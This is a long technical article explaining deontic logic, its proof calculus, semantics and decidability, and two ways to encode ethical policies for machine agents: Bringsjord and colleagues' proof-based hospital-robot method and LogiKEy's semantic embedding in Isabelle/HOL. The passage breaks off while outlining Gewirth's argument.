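# Encoding ethical policies for machine agents through a proof calculus or through semantics

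## What are the semantics and the proof calculus of a logic of duty?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians use it to work out what follows from statements about duties, whether these come from morality, law or an organisation's rules. For example, if a borrower must return a car by noon, then keeping it until one o'clock is forbidden. A deontic logic makes explicit the principle behind this inference.

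Computer scientists took up the subject because a machine can apply such principles mechanically. The makers of a machine agent can write an ethical policy, meaning the principles and specific rules they want it to follow, as formulas of a deontic logic. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should then perform an action only if there is a proof in that logic that the action is permissible. How much assurance the proof gives depends on the logic, which logicians can specify in two different ways. A proof calculus consists of axioms and rules of inference, which determine which formulas a reasoner may derive from others. A semantics states the conditions under which each formula is true. A programmer can build either one into a machine.

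Ernst Mally published the first symbolic logic of duty in 1926. McNamara (2006), in *Deontic Logic*, describes its fatal defect, which is that the axioms make "it ought to be that p" provably equivalent to plain "p", so whatever ought to happen does happen. The field began in earnest with a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. He applied his symbols for duty to names of kinds of act, such as "attending", rather than to sentences, so he had no formula for a violated duty. His successors applied the symbols to sentences, and their revisions led to the system that textbooks call standard deontic logic. A chapter on Xavier Parent's website, also titled *Deontic Logic*, calls the name a misnomer because researchers no longer treat the system as a standard. Other systems still start from it or react against it.

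### The operators

Standard deontic logic adds a single symbol, O, to ordinary propositional logic. If p is a sentence, Op means "it is obligatory that p". With ¬ for "not", two abbreviations supply the rest:

- Pp, "it is permissible that p", stands for ¬O¬p: the opposite of p is not obligatory.
- Fp, "it is forbidden that p", stands for O¬p: the opposite of p is obligatory.

Starting from the obligation operator O is a convention. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), a machine-ethics paper, instead takes "permissible" as given. Its operators apply to maxims, each of which pairs an action with a purpose. It defines "impermissible" as "not permissible" and counts a maxim as obligatory when omitting the action for that purpose is impermissible.

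The definitions leave open whether something can be both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the traditional division of all sentences into the obligatory, the forbidden and the optional (where neither the sentence nor its opposite is obligatory). Propositional logic guarantees that every sentence falls into at least one of these classes. The further claim that no sentence falls into two is substantive and equivalent to the claim that duties never conflict, so a deontic logic has to either adopt it or do without it.

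### The calculus

The calculus has three kinds of axiom and two rules. The arrow → means "if … then".

- **Tautologies:** every formula that is true by its propositional form alone, such as Op ∨ ¬Op ("either p is obligatory or it isn't").
- **Distribution:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
- **No conflict:** Op → ¬O¬p.
- **Modus ponens:** from p and p → q, infer q.
- **Necessitation:** if p is provable without any premises, then so is Op.

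Suppose a hospital robot's policy contains two formulas, O(p → q) and Op, where p is "the robot gives the patient the medication" and q is "the robot records the dose". The first means that it ought to be that the robot records the dose if it gives the medication, and the second means that it ought to be that the robot gives the medication. From these formulas, the calculus proves in seven lines that the robot may record the dose.

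1. O(p → q), a premise from the policy
2. Op, a premise from the policy
3. O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), distribution
4. Op → Oq, by modus ponens from 1 and 3
5. Oq, by modus ponens from 2 and 4
6. Oq → ¬O¬q, no conflict
7. ¬O¬q, by modus ponens from 5 and 6

Line 7 is Pq written out. A formula is *provable* from some premises when a finite derivation like this one leads from them to it, and the sign for this is ⊢. So O(p → q), Op ⊢ Pq. No step depends on what O means, so a program that can match patterns can check all seven lines.

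The derivation did not use necessitation, the rule that a programmer is most likely to get wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues warn that this rule does not allow a reasoner to pass freely from p to Op. It applies only to what is provable without premises. *Boxes and Diamonds* (Zach, 2019), an open textbook of modal logic, builds this restriction into its definition of provability, under which a conclusion follows from premises B₁ to Bₙ when the calculus proves, without premises, the conditional "if B₁, then if B₂, …, then the conclusion".

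Without the restriction on necessitation, the robot could apply the rule to any fact in its database. The calculus would then prove p → Op for every p, and hence also ¬p → O¬p. O¬p implies ¬Op by the no-conflict axiom, so ¬p → ¬Op, which is equivalent to Op → p. Op and p would therefore be equivalent, as they were in Mally's system, and a robot that had failed to record a dose would conclude that it ought not to have recorded it.

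Even when a programmer applies it correctly, necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. Von Wright rejected the rule for this reason, while the Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats it mostly as a convenience that keeps the system within a well-studied family of logics. Together with distribution, necessitation also ensures that if p → q is provable, then so is Op → Oq. Since p → (p ∨ q) is a tautology, a duty to give the medication implies a duty to give the medication or throw it away. The robot fulfills both duties by giving the medication, so the second duty causes no harm directly. However, proving that "give it or throw it away" is permissible does not prove that throwing it away is permissible.

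### The semantics

The other way to specify the logic starts from possible worlds. A world is a complete way things might be, which for propositional logic amounts to an assignment of true or false to every basic sentence. A *model* consists of a set of worlds, a relation that links each world to the worlds that are acceptable by its standards, and a record of which basic sentences are true at which worlds. The relation must be serial, meaning that it links every world to at least one acceptable world.

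Op is true at a world if p is true at all the worlds acceptable from that world. Pp is true if p is true at one or more of them, and Fp is true if p is true at none. The connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if" follow their usual truth tables at each world.

Here is a model for the robot, with a third sentence, s, for "the robot wakes the nurse".

| World | p: gives medication | q: records dose | s: wakes nurse | Acceptable worlds |
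|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | false | false | w₂, w₃ |
| w₂ | true | true | true | w₂ |
| w₃ | true | true | false | w₃ |

Let w₁ be the actual world. The formulas p, p → q and q are true at both acceptable worlds, w₂ and w₃, so Op, O(p → q), Oq and Pq are true at w₁. But q is false at w₁, so the robot ought to record the dose and hasn't. The semantics allows violated duties because w₁ need not be one of the worlds that are acceptable relative to w₁.

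A formula is *true in a model* when it is true at every world of the model. Oq is true in this model because, at each of the three worlds, the robot records the dose in every acceptable world. Ps is true at w₁, which has w₂ among its acceptable worlds, but it is not true in the model because it is false at w₃, whose only acceptable world is w₃ itself.

Seriality is the semantic counterpart of the no-conflict axiom in the calculus. It guarantees that every world has at least one acceptable world. If Op is true at a world, then p is true at all its acceptable worlds, so O¬p cannot also be true there, because p would have to be false at those same acceptable worlds. Without seriality, a world may have no acceptable worlds. Every formula, even a contradiction, is then vacuously true at all of them, so everything is obligatory and nothing is permissible at that world.

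Other conditions on the relation correspond to other axioms. McNamara considers the principle O(Op → p), "it ought to be that duties are fulfilled", which sounds harmless but which the standard calculus cannot prove. He shows this with three worlds, i, j and k. The only world acceptable from i is j, and the only one acceptable from j is k. Since p is true at k and false at j, Op is true at j but the duty is unfulfilled there. Because j is acceptable from i, the principle fails at i. It becomes valid if every acceptable world must also be acceptable from itself.

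Some authors replace the yes-or-no relation with a ranking of worlds from better to worse, and define the obligatory as what holds in all the best ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this gives the same logic as long as there is always a best world. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) still builds on possible worlds to reason about obligations as actions change a situation, and cites earlier work that defined obligation as truth in all the most ideal alternatives.

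### Entailment and countermodels

A formula can be true in one model without the policy committing the robot to it. In the table, Ps is true at w₁ only because s is true at w₂. If s were false at w₂, Ps would be false at w₁, but the two policy formulas would still be true there, since the policy has nothing to do with waking the nurse. A policy commits the robot to whatever holds regardless of how such details are filled in, which is to say, whatever the policy entails. Premises *entail* a conclusion, written ⊨, when the conclusion is true at every world, in every serial model, at which all the premises are true.

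Like Zach's, the definition applies at each world separately. If it required the premises to be true at every world in a model, p would entail Op, because a sentence that is true at every world is true at all acceptable worlds. This would repeat the misuse of necessitation in the semantics.

O(p → q) and Op entail Oq. If both are true at a world, then p → q and p are true at each of its acceptable worlds, so q is true there as well. Seriality then gives Pq.

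Oq no longer follows if we weaken the second premise from "it ought to be that the robot gives the medication" (Op) to "the robot gives the medication" (p). We can show this by changing one row of the table, so that at w₃ the robot neither gives the medication nor records a dose. At w₁, p is true. O(p → q) is also true there, because "if the robot gives the medication, it records the dose" is true at w₃, where the robot doesn't give the medication. But q is false at w₃, so Oq is false at w₁. This altered model is a *countermodel*, a model with a world at which the premises are true and the proposed conclusion is false.

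Anyone who writes conditional rules for a machine will run into this case. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, give it as their reason for writing "if p, then q is a duty" as p → Oq, with the operator on the consequent alone. Oq then follows from p and p → Oq by modus ponens. The two formulas look like translations of the same English sentence, but a robot using the wrong one would give the medication without deriving a duty to record it.

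### How the two specifications fit together

Nothing so far guarantees that the calculus and the semantics agree. Two theorems establish it.

A proof calculus is *sound* if whatever is provable in it is entailed. To show soundness, a logician checks each axiom and rule. The argument about acceptable worlds that took O(p → q) and Op to Oq is the check for distribution, and the argument from seriality is the check for no conflict. Modus ponens preserves truth at each world. Necessitation preserves validity because a formula true at every world of every model is also true at all acceptable worlds. The seven-line derivation therefore shows, without a separate semantic check, that Pq holds wherever the two policy formulas do.

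*Completeness* is the converse, that whatever is entailed is provable, and it is much harder to show. Its proof relies on the notion of a *consistent* set of formulas, one from which no contradiction is provable. The set O(p → q), Op, ¬Oq is inconsistent, since the first two formulas prove Oq. Propositional logic alone cannot derive this contradiction, because it treats O(p → q), Op and Oq as unrelated sentences. The set O(p → q), Op, p, ¬q is consistent, since all four formulas are true in world w₁ of the original table, even though the robot breaks its policy there.

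The completeness proof that Zach sets out builds a model from consistent sets of formulas. If a conclusion is not provable from some premises, then the premises together with the negation of the conclusion form a consistent set. We extend this set by going through all the formulas of the language in order, adding each one if the set stays consistent and its negation if not. The resulting set contains every formula or its negation, and sets of this kind serve as the worlds of the model. One world is acceptable from another if it contains every formula p for which the other contains Op. The no-conflict axiom ensures that this relation is serial. A formula is true at a world exactly when the world contains it, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false at the world built from the original set. Hence every unprovable inference has a countermodel, and the altered table is an example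 for the premises p and O(p → q) and the conclusion Oq. McNamara states that standard deontic logic is both sound and complete for the class of all serial models.

The two theorems explain why automated reasoning uses proofs to show that a conclusion follows and countermodels to show that it does not. A proof is finite, but by soundness its conclusion holds in all of the infinitely many models of its premises, which nobody could check one by one. Finding models in which the conclusion is true is not enough, however many are found, since the next one might refute it. A single countermodel shows, again by soundness, that no proof exists, whereas a program that has searched for an hour without finding a proof may simply not have searched long enough.

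In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre apply both kinds of tool to rules from European data-protection law, using a different deontic logic in which norms are pairs of conditions and consequences. They asked whether a company had to erase data that it had processed unlawfully, and two theorem provers returned a proof within a few milliseconds. The provers failed on two further queries, which left the answers open until Nitpick, a program that searches for countermodels, found one for each and so showed that the answer was "no".

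Standard deontic logic is *decidable*, which means that a mechanical procedure can in principle answer every question of the form "does this conclusion follow from these premises?" correctly after finitely many steps. One such procedure generates all proofs in order of length and, in parallel, all finite models in order of size, until it finds either a proof of the conclusion or a countermodel. It works because any conclusion that has a countermodel has a finite one. Merging all worlds in a countermodel that agree on every part of the formula in question produces a countermodel with at most 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the number of parts, counting the formula itself. Zach proves decidability this way for a stronger logic, and the argument carries over because merging worlds preserves seriality.

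For the failed inference above, the formula to test is p → (O(p → q) → Oq). It has seven parts, so if it has a countermodel, it has one with at most 128 worlds. Even three labelled worlds and two basic sentences allow 21,952 serial models, so nobody runs the procedure in this naive form. Furbach and colleagues instead translated standard deontic logic into a description logic, a formalism designed for reasoning about categories, and passed the result to a theorem prover called Hyper. To test whether a norm followed from a policy, they added the norm's negation to the policy and used Hyper to check for an inconsistency. If Hyper found one, the norm followed.

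### Duties that belong to an agent

Everything above concerns what ought to *be*. The formula Oq doesn't specify who records the dose, so a nurse could satisfy the duty as well as the robot. A policy for machines needs to assign duties to someone, so logicians add operators for agency, often under the name STIT, from "seeing to it that". *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) applies the agency operator to "the door is closed" to get "agent i sees to it that the apartment door is closed", which means that the door is closed through a choice the agent has made.

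A second operator expresses "the agent ought to see to it that p". Bringsjord and colleagues insist that this differs from "it ought to be the case that the agent sees to it that p", which puts the impersonal operator in front of a sentence about an agent. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) draws a related distinction between what ought to be the case *for* an agent and the stronger claim about what the agent ought to see to, which it traces to the philosopher John Horty. Horty's truth conditions for the stronger claim extend the idea of truth in all the best worlds to the choices open to an agent.

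## How is an ethical policy encoded through a proof calculus?

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello tried out their proof requirement (no action without a proof that it is permissible) on Horty's logic, in an imagined hospital where robots give injections and manage life support. With such proofs, Bringsjord and colleagues hope to establish two conditions on the robots' conduct:

1. Robots take only permissible actions.
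2. Robots perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts between actions.

The proof requirement satisfies only the first condition. A robot that finds no proofs and stands still all night meets that condition, even if a patient is lying in pain. To meet the second condition, the robot must also look for proofs that actions are obligatory and carry out the actions it proves obligatory.

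### From an English policy to formulas

The method begins with a policy in English, which Bringsjord and colleagues call an ethical code. They do not favor any ethical theory, and overseers may combine several. For example, overseers could regulate doses of painkillers on utilitarian grounds, which consider only consequences, but treat mercy killing as a matter of strict duty. Ethicists who know the hospital then add specific rules that classify medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

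Logicians translate this policy into formulas. They can prove little about a particular night on the ward from the translation alone, so they add two more sets of formulas. The first is an "ethics-free" ontology, which sets the vocabulary, with predicates such as *Patient*, *Medication* and *Surgical-Procedure*. It also contains general truths about time, events, actions and agents, such as the axiom that "later than" is transitive. The second set contains the domain facts, which describe the place where the robot works, including the hospital's floor plan.

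Suppose the policy requires a robot to bring pain medication within ten minutes of a request. To prove that the robot must leave for room 12 now, a theorem prover needs that rule, the ontology's ordering of moments, and the facts about who called, when, and how far away room 12 is.

The machine receives all three sets of formulas and the means to draw conclusions from them. To provide those means, Bringsjord and colleagues "encode not the semantics of the logic, but its proof calculus". Logicians still need the semantics to show that the calculus is sound, but the robot only applies rules to formulas, as it does in the seven-line proof that it may record a dose. Bringsjord's group made the same choice in the richer "cognitive calculi" that it built later.

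Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that the three sets would together contain at most about four million formulas, and they thought the theorem provers of 2006 could search that many fast enough. They conceded that proofs are slower in more expressive logics.

The last component is an interactive reasoning system, such as Arkoudas's Athena, for the human overseers. They can use it to query theorem provers and model finders, and use the answers in their own reasoning about the policy.

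### Reasons for choosing the calculus

Some of the arguments that Bringsjord and colleagues give support using logic in general. Ethicists already state their theories and dilemmas in sentences and reason about them logically, and logic has a long record of success in computer science. These are reasons to write the policy as formulas, but they don't favor the calculus over the semantics, because both apply to the same formulas.

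Their argument from trust is more relevant to the choice of a proof calculus. A robot that has behaved well in a thousand trials may still misbehave in the next one. A proof covers every case in which its premises are true, and other people and programs can check it line by line.

Bringsjord and colleagues insist on natural deduction, a style of calculus in which one makes suppositions and later discharges them, because people can only check proofs they can read. Their sample proof derives ¬q → ¬p from p → q. They assume p → q and ¬q, then suppose p for the sake of contradiction. Modus ponens yields q, which contradicts ¬q, so p is false. They wrote this proof in NDL, a language by Arkoudas in which a proof is a program that outputs the theorem when run.

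Many automated provers instead use resolution. They convert the premises and the negated conclusion into a list of "or" statements and combine these in pairs until a contradiction appears. Resolution suits machines, but Bringsjord and colleagues consider its proofs impenetrable to nearly everyone. They still recommend Vampire, which uses a form of resolution, for its speed. If a robot finds its proofs with Vampire, someone has to translate them before an overseer can read them.

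Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already addressed a version of this problem for an epistemic logic, a logic of what agents know. In *Metareasoning for Multi-agent Epistemic Logics* (2004), they encoded the logic's calculus in Athena and used fast first-order provers to search for proofs. A user can convert the prover's output directly into a proof in the epistemic logic. If the semantics is translated into first-order logic instead, the prover returns a proof about possible worlds and the relations between them. With the calculus encoded, a hospital's overseers would read about duties and medication, the terms in which they wrote the policy.

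### Encoding Horty's logic

The hospital case needs two operators. We can write ought(R1, p) for "robot R1 ought to see to it that p" and does(R1, p) for "robot R1 sees to it that p".

*Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007) presents a simplified version of Horty's semantics. Every possible world has a numerical value, and each agent's options divide the worlds into groups. When an agent chooses an option, it restricts what can happen to the worlds in one group, and it sees to it that p if p is true in all of them. One option dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other agents do. Roughly, an agent ought to see to it that p if all its undominated options guarantee p.

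The word "roughly" allows for cases with no best option. Murakami gives the example of an agent that can choose any natural number, where the number is also the value of the result, so every choice is worse than some other choice. The agent still ought to see to it that the number is greater than 2, because any choice of 2 or less is worse than 3, and every choice better than 3 is also greater than 2. It has no duty to choose an even number, because every even number is worse than some larger odd number.

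None of these values appear in the calculus. Murakami's axioms govern an operator for "true in every possible world", the "does" operators, the "ought" operators, and the interactions among them. Further axioms express the independence of agents, meaning that if each agent can choose an option separately, they can all choose those options together. Murakami proved that the axioms are complete and that the logic is decidable. It also follows from the proof that every consistent formula has a finite model in which worlds have only the values 0 and 1. The same axioms also fit a semantics in which each agent has its own values. So although Horty's logic is called "utilitarian", a robot that runs its calculus derives consequences from duties without comparing outcomes.

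Murakami dates the implementation of this logic to papers that Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello published in 2005 and 2006. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi write in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) that the group used Athena to encode a natural deduction system for the logic.

Athena works in first-order logic, where predicates apply to objects and not to formulas. "R1 ought to see to it that p", where p is a formula, therefore has no direct translation. The encoding instead treats the formulas of the deontic logic as objects and the deontic logic's rules of inference as rules about those objects. Athena can then be used to reason *about* the deontic logic.

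Bringsjord and colleagues also describe a simpler version that readers can try with any first-order prover. The operators and connectives become functions that build formulas out of formulas, and a single predicate, T, marks theorems. Suppose a policy called Humane-both forbids R1 to end a patient's life support. The corresponding formula is

Humane-both → T(ought(R1, not(terminate))).

The calculus needs encoding as well. For example, modus ponens becomes the axiom that, for all x and y, if T(if(x, y)) and T(x), then T(y).

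Because the encoding treats states of affairs as objects, like other formulas, it can quantify over them with an ordinary quantifier. Bringsjord and colleagues note that formalizing Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to harm humans, requires a quantifier over states of affairs, which the logic of the hospital case lacks. The encoding can express the law as follows: for every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p injures y, then T(ought(x, not(p))).

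The predicate T also makes it easy to repeat the mistake of turning every fact in the database into a duty. Its name suggests logical truth, but the formula for Humane-both applies T to a duty that exists only under one policy. A programmer who uses T for such premises makes that mistake by writing necessitation as T(x) → T(ought(R1, x)).

### Two robots in an intensive care unit

Bringsjord and colleagues consider two robots and one bad action for each. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is slowly recovering. R1 could *terminate* the life support, without human authorization, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, which only a very costly drug controls. R2 could *delay* the medication to save the hospital money.

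The overseers have four candidate policies. The names below replace the letters in the paper, since O already stands for obligation.

| Policy | Letter in the paper | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | J | Harsh → ought(R1, terminate) |
| Harsh-both | J★ | Harsh-both → Harsh; Harsh-both → ought(R2, delay) |
| Humane | O | Humane → ought(R2, ¬delay) |
| Humane-both | O★ | Humane-both → Humane; Humane-both → ought(R1, ¬terminate) |

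The paper writes each "-both" policy in the form A → B ∧ A → C, without brackets. The example works only if this means (A → B) ∧ (A → C), which is how Furbach and colleagues read it when they re-encoded the case in description logic. But ∧ conventionally binds more tightly than →, so a prover might parse the formula as A → ((B ∧ A) → C). Humane-both would then no longer imply Humane, and R2 would have no duty to deliver the medication on time.

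Four more formulas assign an outcome to each combination of actions:

| | R2 gives the medication on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 maintains life support** | best | bad |
| **R1 terminates life support** | very bad | worst |

The top left cell, for example, stands for does(R1, ¬terminate) ∧ does(R2, ¬delay) → best. Bringsjord and colleagues mark the outcomes with plus signs, minus signs and exclamation marks rather than numbers, which might suggest that the overseers had to be utilitarians. The prover treats these marks as just four sentences and would accept the same proofs with "best" and "worst" swapped.

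The final premise is that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it sees to it that p. In symbols, ought(a, ought(a, p)) → does(a, p), where a is R1 or R2. Bringsjord and colleagues give the example of a meeting. Your obligation to arrive on time is more severe if you are obligated to see to it that you are obligated to arrive on time.

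They then ask of each policy whether it proves the best outcome. The answer is yes for Humane-both and no for the other three.

### What the "yes" depends on

The proof for Humane-both runs as follows.

1. Humane-both, a supposition
2. Humane, from 1
3. ought(R2, ¬delay), from 2
4. ought(R1, ¬terminate), from 1
5. ought(R2, ought(R2, ¬delay)) and ought(R1, ought(R1, ¬terminate)), from 3 and 4
6. does(R2, ¬delay) and does(R1, ¬terminate), from 5, because the robots meet stringent obligations
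7. best, from 6 and the outcome formula

The policy contains no stringent obligations, so step 5 of the proof must turn ordinary duties into stringent ones. Murakami's semantics justifies this step. Whether R1 ought to maintain life support depends on R1's options and the values of the worlds, which stay the same whichever option R1 takes. If the duty exists, every option guarantees that it exists, and R1 therefore ought to see to it that it exists. All duties in this logic are thus stringent, so the final premise amounts to the assumption that the robots do everything they ought to do.

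Bringsjord and colleagues call the premise a "natural and key assumption", but they also liken it to a theorem of modal logic, "if p is possibly necessary, then p is necessary". The comparison fails because the theorem keeps its inner operator in the conclusion, while the premise moves from "ought" to "does". A small countermodel shows that the duty can hold without the action. Suppose R1 can either maintain life support, in a world of value 1, or terminate it, in a world of value 0, and R2 has no choice to make. In both worlds, R1 ought to maintain life support and ought to see to it that it has this duty. Yet in the world of value 0, R1 terminates life support. Since the calculus is sound, it cannot prove the premise.

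Without the premise that the robots fulfil their duties, Humane-both would fail the test like the other policies, because a robot could have all the right duties and ignore them. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that neither robot can perform a misdeed under Humane-both, but they assume this obedience as a premise, which is their second condition on conduct restricted to the two robots. An engineer could make the premise true by building a controller that reliably carries out every action the robot proves obligatory, and the proof would then depend on that controller. Furbach and colleagues did not need the premise because they queried only ideal worlds, where the robots keep their duties by definition.

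### What the three "no" answers depend on

A failed search for a proof does not show that no proof exists, so overseers need a countermodel to justify each "no". Bringsjord and colleagues accept this and require the overseers' reasoning system to include a model finder. Overseers therefore need models to reject a policy, even in a method that encodes only the calculus.

The table shows what follows from each policy if the robots do everything they ought to do.

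| Policy | Duties | Possible outcomes | Does it prove "best"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | R1 terminates | very bad, worst | no |
| Harsh-both | R1 terminates, R2 delays | worst | no |
| Humane | R2 doesn't delay | best, very bad | no |
| Humane-both | R1 doesn't terminate, R2 doesn't delay | best | yes |

For Harsh, a countermodel is a world in which R1 terminates the life support, R2 gives the medication on time and "best" is false. R1 has a duty to terminate only if the worlds where it terminates have higher values in Horty's sense, even though the overseers label the result "very bad". The countermodel therefore contains two rankings, one that generates the duties of the policy under test and one that the overseers use to judge that policy.

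The same combination of actions refutes Humane when the worlds are given different values. Worlds in which R2 delivers the medication on time now have the higher value, and R1's choice doesn't affect it. R1 therefore has no duty either way and may terminate the life support without breaking the policy.

It may also leave it on, in which case the best outcome occurs. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that the best outcome "can be obtained only if" Humane-both is operative. Their queries show that, of the four policies, only Humane-both *guarantees* that outcome.

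The test also passes inconsistent policies. Suppose a committee adopts Harsh and Humane-both together. R1 then has a duty to terminate the life support and a duty not to, and since the robots fulfill all their duties, it does both. A contradiction proves every formula in classical logic, so the combined policy passes the test by proving "best", though it also proves "worst". Before overseers rely on a "yes", they should have the model finder produce at least one model in which the policy and all the other premises are true.

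### Choosing a policy and permitting an action

Murakami summarizes the hospital case by saying that the system picks an ethical code that produces a desirable outcome. Dyoub and colleagues likewise describe the queries as a way to decide which code should be operative. Overseers can run all four queries before either robot starts its shift. The proof requirement, however, applies to each individual action. When R2 is at the bedside with the medication, it needs a proof that it may give the medication now, and none of the four queries provides one.

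Such a proof would be short. We can define permission as in standard deontic logic, so that R2 may see to p if it is not the case that R2 ought to see to ¬p. With Humane-both in force, R2 derives ought(R2, ¬delay) as before. Duties cannot conflict in Horty's logic, so ¬ought(R2, delay) follows, and R2 may give the medication on time. This proof doesn't use the outcome labels or the premise that robots keep their duties. If R1 tries to prove that it may terminate the life support, it will instead find a proof of ought(R1, ¬terminate), so terminating is forbidden.

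These proofs are easy because the example has only two actions and Humane-both covers both. Bringsjord and colleagues say that a real policy would classify every basic action open to the robots. A robot may still get no answer, either because the prover runs out of time or because the formulas prove neither that an action is permissible nor that it is forbidden. Bringsjord and colleagues then require the robot to consult humans and suspend its behavior while a team of overseers investigates using the interactive reasoning system.

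Suspending a robot can break the policy. If R2 stops work while the overseers deliberate, its patient waits for pain medication, and Humane-both forbids this delay. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how long a robot may search before it calls for help, and which of its tasks it continues in the meantime.

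## How is a policy encoded by writing its truth conditions into a theorem prover?

The robots in Bringsjord's hospital apply rules to formulas, and only the logicians who justify those rules reason about possible worlds. In semantic embedding, a programmer instead writes the truth conditions into the machine, so that "it is obligatory that p" becomes a statement about acceptable worlds, and leaves the reasoning about worlds to an existing theorem prover. This requires a host logic that can express the truth conditions and already has good provers.

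*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework built on this technique. Its host logic is classical higher-order logic (HOL), which quantifies over properties and functions, whereas first-order logic quantifies only over individuals, such as patients or worlds. The paper mostly uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks HOL proofs and can call on automated provers to find them.

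### Duty as a defined term

A sentence of deontic logic can be true at some worlds and false at others, so HOL can represent it as a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". In the three-world model of the medication robot, the sentence q ("the robot records the dose") is the function that returns "false" for w₁ and "true" for w₂ and w₃. The operators turn such functions into new ones. Below, "λw." followed by a formula is the function that gives each world w the formula's truth value, and R(w, v) means that world v is acceptable from world w.

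| Deontic logic | Definition in HOL |
|---|---|
| ¬p | λw. not p(w) |
| p → q | λw. if p(w), then q(w) |
| Op | λw. for every world v, if R(w, v), then p(v) |
| Pp | ¬O¬p |
| p is valid | for every world w, p(w) |

Standard deontic logic needs one axiom besides these definitions, seriality: for every world w there is a world v such that R(w, v).

The programmer doesn't have to enter the distribution axiom, the no-conflict axiom or the rule of necessitation, because they are now theorems. Benzmüller and colleagues point out that distribution and necessitation follow from the definitions alone, while the no-conflict axiom also requires seriality.

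The programmer doesn't have to write a rule of necessitation, so they can't get it wrong. They can still make the same mistake when entering facts. LogiKEy therefore has a second, weaker notion of validity, truth at the actual world. The rules of a policy should be entered as true at every world. A fact such as "the robot has not recorded the dose" should be entered as true only at the actual world, because entering it as true at every world would turn it into a duty.

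### A policy translated line by line

The medication robot's policy consisted of O(p → q) and Op, where p is "the robot gives the medication". With a as the actual world, Isabelle unfolds the first formula as follows.

1. O(p → q) is true at a.
2. For every world v, if R(a, v), then p → q is true at v (definition of O).
3. For every world v, if R(a, v), then if p(v), then q(v) (definition of →).

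The second formula becomes "for every world v, if R(a, v), then p(v)". The conclusion we want, Pq, becomes "there is a world v such that R(a, v) and q(v)". We can now prove that the robot may record the dose.

1. R(a, b) for some world b, by seriality
2. p(b), from 1 and the translation of Op
3. q(b), from 1, 2 and the translation of O(p → q)
4. There is a world v such that R(a, v) and q(v), from 1 and 3

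The deontic calculus reached the same conclusion in seven lines. A program can check either derivation, so a machine with an embedded semantics also has proofs. But those proofs are in the host logic, so an overseer who asks why the robot may record the dose will get an answer about b, a world that does not appear in the policy.

The overseer can also have a proof in the terms of the policy. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) derived the axioms and rules of a propositional calculus from the definitions, then withheld the definitions from the provers. Restricted to the calculus, the provers found a proof of p → p from two axioms and modus ponens. This restricted search failed for another formula, but Isabelle found a proof once it could unfold the definitions. A robot could therefore use the definitions for faster search, and look for a proof in the calculus when somebody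 wants to read one.

### The layers of LogiKEy

LogiKEy has three layers on top of HOL. The first is the logic layer, which contains the definitions in the table. The second contains the ethical or legal theory, which here is the two formulas about medication. The third is the application layer, which contains the facts of a particular case and the component of the machine that uses the theory.

Benzmüller and colleagues expect problems in a higher layer to force changes in a lower one, including changes to the logic itself. Such changes are easy to make because a whole logic fits in a short file. For example, their embedding of a logic of conditional duty takes about thirty lines. When standard deontic logic failed in their data-protection study, they imported that file instead and reran their queries. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses the same modularity to check language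 models' reasoning about norms under different deontic logics.

In the application layer, an ethical reasoner sits between the machine's planner and its actuators. The planner proposes actions, and the machine carries out a critical action only after the reasoner has assessed it against the policy. Designers could add the proof requirement here by allowing such an action only if it is proved permissible. By 2019, Benzmüller and colleagues had tried out the logics and theories but had left applications in cars, smart homes and social robots to future research.

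Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, works from the same definitions as the provers, and people can use it to test a policy or the logic itself. For example, Benzmüller tested a formula that amounts, for duties, to Op → OOp, assuming that every world is acceptable from itself. Nitpick returned a countermodel with three worlds. From w₃, the acceptable worlds are w₁ and w₃, and p is true at both, so Op is true at w₃. But w₂ is acceptable from w₁ and p is false at w₂, so Op is false at w₁, which makes OOp false at w₃.

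Nitpick prints its countermodels as long lists of function values. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, consider this output almost unreadable, and their students use a tool that draws the countermodels as graphs of worlds and arrows.

A more serious limitation is that Nitpick searches only finite models, and some logics have none. One example is a temporal version of STIT, the logic of "seeing to it that", which a student embedded in HOL. For a policy in that logic, Nitpick can neither confirm that the policy is consistent nor show that a conclusion doesn't follow from it.

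### Gewirth's principle as a test of scale

Two formulas about medication don't show that the method can handle a serious ethical theory. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, chose a much harder case, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. In outline, the argument runs:

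1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them.
6. The same holds for everyone who acts on purposes, so they all have this right.

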